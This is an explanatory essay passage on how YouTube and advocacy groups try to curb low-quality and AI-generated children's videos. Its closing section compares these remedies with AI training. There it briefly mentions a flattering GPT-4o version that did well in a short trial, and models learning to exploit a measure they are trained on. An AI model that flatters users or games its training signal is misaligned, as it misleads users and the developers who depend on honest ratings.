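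Cunningham and colleagues report that few users ever change how a platform ranks content for them, so default settings can matter more than optional ones. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when the setting was already on. A strict default would presumably protect far more children than the same option in a menu.

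Experts know more about child development than most parents, but they can't review every video. YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), so 10,000 reviewers would each have to watch more than 2,000 a day. Experts also disagree about which videos are good. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Fortune that only about 5% of YouTube videos for children under 8 are high quality, and that even the quality of those is disputed.

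### The Fairplay letter

Platforms can also limit which videos the recommender has to choose from. In April 2026, Fairplay asked YouTube to do this in an open letter from more than 200 organisations and experts, including the American Federation of Teachers. Gioino (2026), in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, lists its demands:

- Label all AI-generated videos.
- Ban them from YouTube Kids, and ban AI-generated "made for kids" videos from the main site.
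- Stop recommending AI-generated videos to anyone under 18.
- Let parents turn off AI-generated videos.
- Stop investing in AI-generated videos for children. Google's AI Futures Fund has backed Animaj, a studio that makes them.

Franz later said at Brookings that the parents' filter should be on by default.

YouTube replied that it already limited AI-generated content in the Kids app to "a small set of high-quality channels", that parents could block channels, and that it was developing labels for the app. It also said the 15 channels named in the New York Times investigation were not in the Kids app, and that it had removed videos that broke its child safety rules. Franz objected that YouTube seemed to act mainly on channels that got press coverage. She argued that the 2017 removals showed it could act on a larger scale.

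The reply about the Kids app is a fair answer to one demand, but many small children watch the main site on a parent's phone. Parents also have to block channels one at a time, although the supply of channels is practically endless. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reports that YouTube still offered no way to block AI content altogether in November 2026.

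Fairplay's proposals have a weakness too, because they sort videos by how they were made. A ban on AI-generated videos would remove a careful teacher's AI-animated alphabet and leave a worthless unboxing video made with a camera. The practical case for a ban is that reviewers can't judge the quality of millions of videos, and it would remove the cheapest way to flood the platform. But it would also give producers a reason to hide their use of AI, and hiding it gets easier as the tools improve.

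YouTube's labeling rules require producers to disclose AI only when a video makes a real person seem to do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) points out that obviously unreal footage needs no label, which would exempt most AI cartoons, and questions how much labels can do for children who can't read. A label affects the loop only if a parent acts on it or software uses it to filter recommendations.

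### The removals of 2026

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made combating low-quality AI video a priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). That January, Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels were gone. YouTube had deleted 11, and the other five had no videos left, according to Net Influencer. Together, the 16 had about 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views and, by Kapwing's estimate, earned $9.8 million a year. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) puts the number of channels gone at 18 or more. Kapwing's list covered AI slop in general, and one of the largest channels had made *Dragon Ball* videos.

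Removing a channel takes away its subscribers and future income, so it should discourage imitators. But removal comes late, in this case after billions of views. Producers also lose less than they used to because they can generate replacement videos cheaply, though YouTube forbids them to open new channels to get around a suspension. And if YouTube deletes the channels that look most like slop, the ones left will be those that hold viewers just as well without looking like slop.

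In March, YouTube began asking some viewers "does this feel like AI slop?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. This could help with videos that adults watch. But the question is about how a video feels, so a cheap hand-drawn cartoon might score badly and a polished AI video might pass.

The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026) reports that some users suspected YouTube would use their answers to train its own AI. The coverage includes no evidence of this. If Google did reward a video generator for avoiding the "extremely" rating, it would be training the generator to make slop that people don't recognize.

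Some human producers say the campaign has hurt them too. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make their own videos but never appear on camera, a format many AI channels also use. They believe YouTube's recommender now favours visible hosts. This is plausible, but the complaints don't show how many channels lost viewers or why. At YouTube's scale, even a filter that wrongly flagged only one video in 1,000 could make up to 20,000 mistakes a day.

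A preference for visible hosts would be a strange measure of quality in children's video, because it would favour an adult unwrapping toys over a well-made animated story.

### Autoplay, time limits and pay

Other remedies make it easier to stop watching without changing the videos. In Kleinberg's model, autoplay raises *p* and a suggested break lowers it. If turning autoplay off cut *p* from 0.75 to 0.5 in the example above, the viewer would watch three videos instead of five and gain 3 instead of 1. A suggested break should make little difference to a viewer who still wants to watch.

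That theory applies to adults who can decide to leave. Franz argued at Brookings that young children especially need natural stopping points, which autoplay removes. Radesky advises parents to set a fixed amount of viewing at the same time each day, so that children don't ask for videos whenever they are bored, and to hide YouTube Shorts where they can. YouTube extended supervised accounts, which give parents this kind of control, to the Middle East and Turkey in July 2026, amid pressure from regulators, according to Arab News' *YouTube rolls out supervised children’s accounts to MENA and Turkiye* (2026).

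A firm time limit also caps the watch time a recommender can gain. If a child will watch for 30 minutes regardless, the recommender can't credit a video with causing two more hours of viewing. Videos still compete to fill those 30 minutes, so a limit does little to improve them. The limit also works only if a parent enforces it when the child protests.

Cutting pay affects producers instead. YouTube can limit or remove ads on individual low-quality children's videos, and can stop paying a channel that focuses on them. In March 2026, it also ended ad payments for shocking videos that show young-looking characters, human or not, in distress with gore or body parts. That rule would have covered some of the Elsagate cartoons.

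In July, YouTube published more detailed guidance on the "generic or repetitive" and "unsatisfying or off-putting" content it won't pay for, but told Tubefilter that this was "not a new policy". The company still pays for AI-generated videos that it considers original. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* reports that YouTube vice president Matt Halprin stressed that the company sees AI as valuable. By December, YouTube had gone further with AI music, cutting it off from subscription revenue but not banning it (Campbell, 2026, *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue*).

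Selective payment is better targeted than the fall in advertising income after 2020, which hurt good and bad children's channels alike. But it depends on judging quality correctly. YouTube tells producers that its reviewers "can't check every video" and may focus on a channel's newest videos, its most viewed ones and those with the most watch time. A producer could keep those videos acceptable and still earn money from low-quality ones.

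The rules also bar payment for videos that repeatedly put characters in the same situation with the same outcome. Many good programmes for two-year-olds do something close to that, because small children enjoy repetition. A channel that has lost its ads can still reach children, unless YouTube also stops recommending it.

Franz doubts that companies will make large changes voluntarily. At Brookings, she supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress that would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to consider children's interests when designing their products. The bill was still a proposal in July 2026. Franz points out that the existing privacy law lets platforms profit from keeping children watching. A duty of care would apply more directly to design choices such as autoplay. But somebody would still have to decide what serves a child's interests, and a company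 could meet a vague duty with paperwork.

### Which remedies would work for chatbots?

Changes to the score carry over most easily to AI models trained on human ratings. YouTube's experience with "trashy" videos is a reason to run longer trials, since the flattering version of GPT-4o also did well in a short one. AI companies can also check the model against a separate measure of what they actually want, such as whether a program works, without training on that measure. If they train on it, the model can learn to exploit it too.

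Dropping a bad signal works for both video platforms and AI training. A company that stops rewarding its model for thumbs-up ratings is doing much the same as a platform that stops paying for low-quality videos, except that the model, unlike a video creator, has no income to protect and won't open a new channel. Turning off autoplay has an equivalent when a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, but not when the ratings come from paid raters, who stop when the work is done.

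Approved lists carry over less well to chatbots. A platform can check a video once and show it to a million children, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a company has to check answers as they appear or limit what the model can do.

Parental approval depends on someone who understands the material better than the judge and has the authority to overrule them. A parent can do this for a toddler watching a cartoon, and an expert can do it when ordinary raters judge a medical answer. A company can also reasonably refuse to let its chatbot encourage a user to go back to drugs. But chatbot users are mostly adults, and a company that often overrules what they want for their own good needs a better justification than a parent does. When even experts can't check the work, nobody can play the parent's role. Giving the judge a critic that points out mistakes, as Kenton and colleagues did,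 can help, but the judge still has to decide whether the critic is right.
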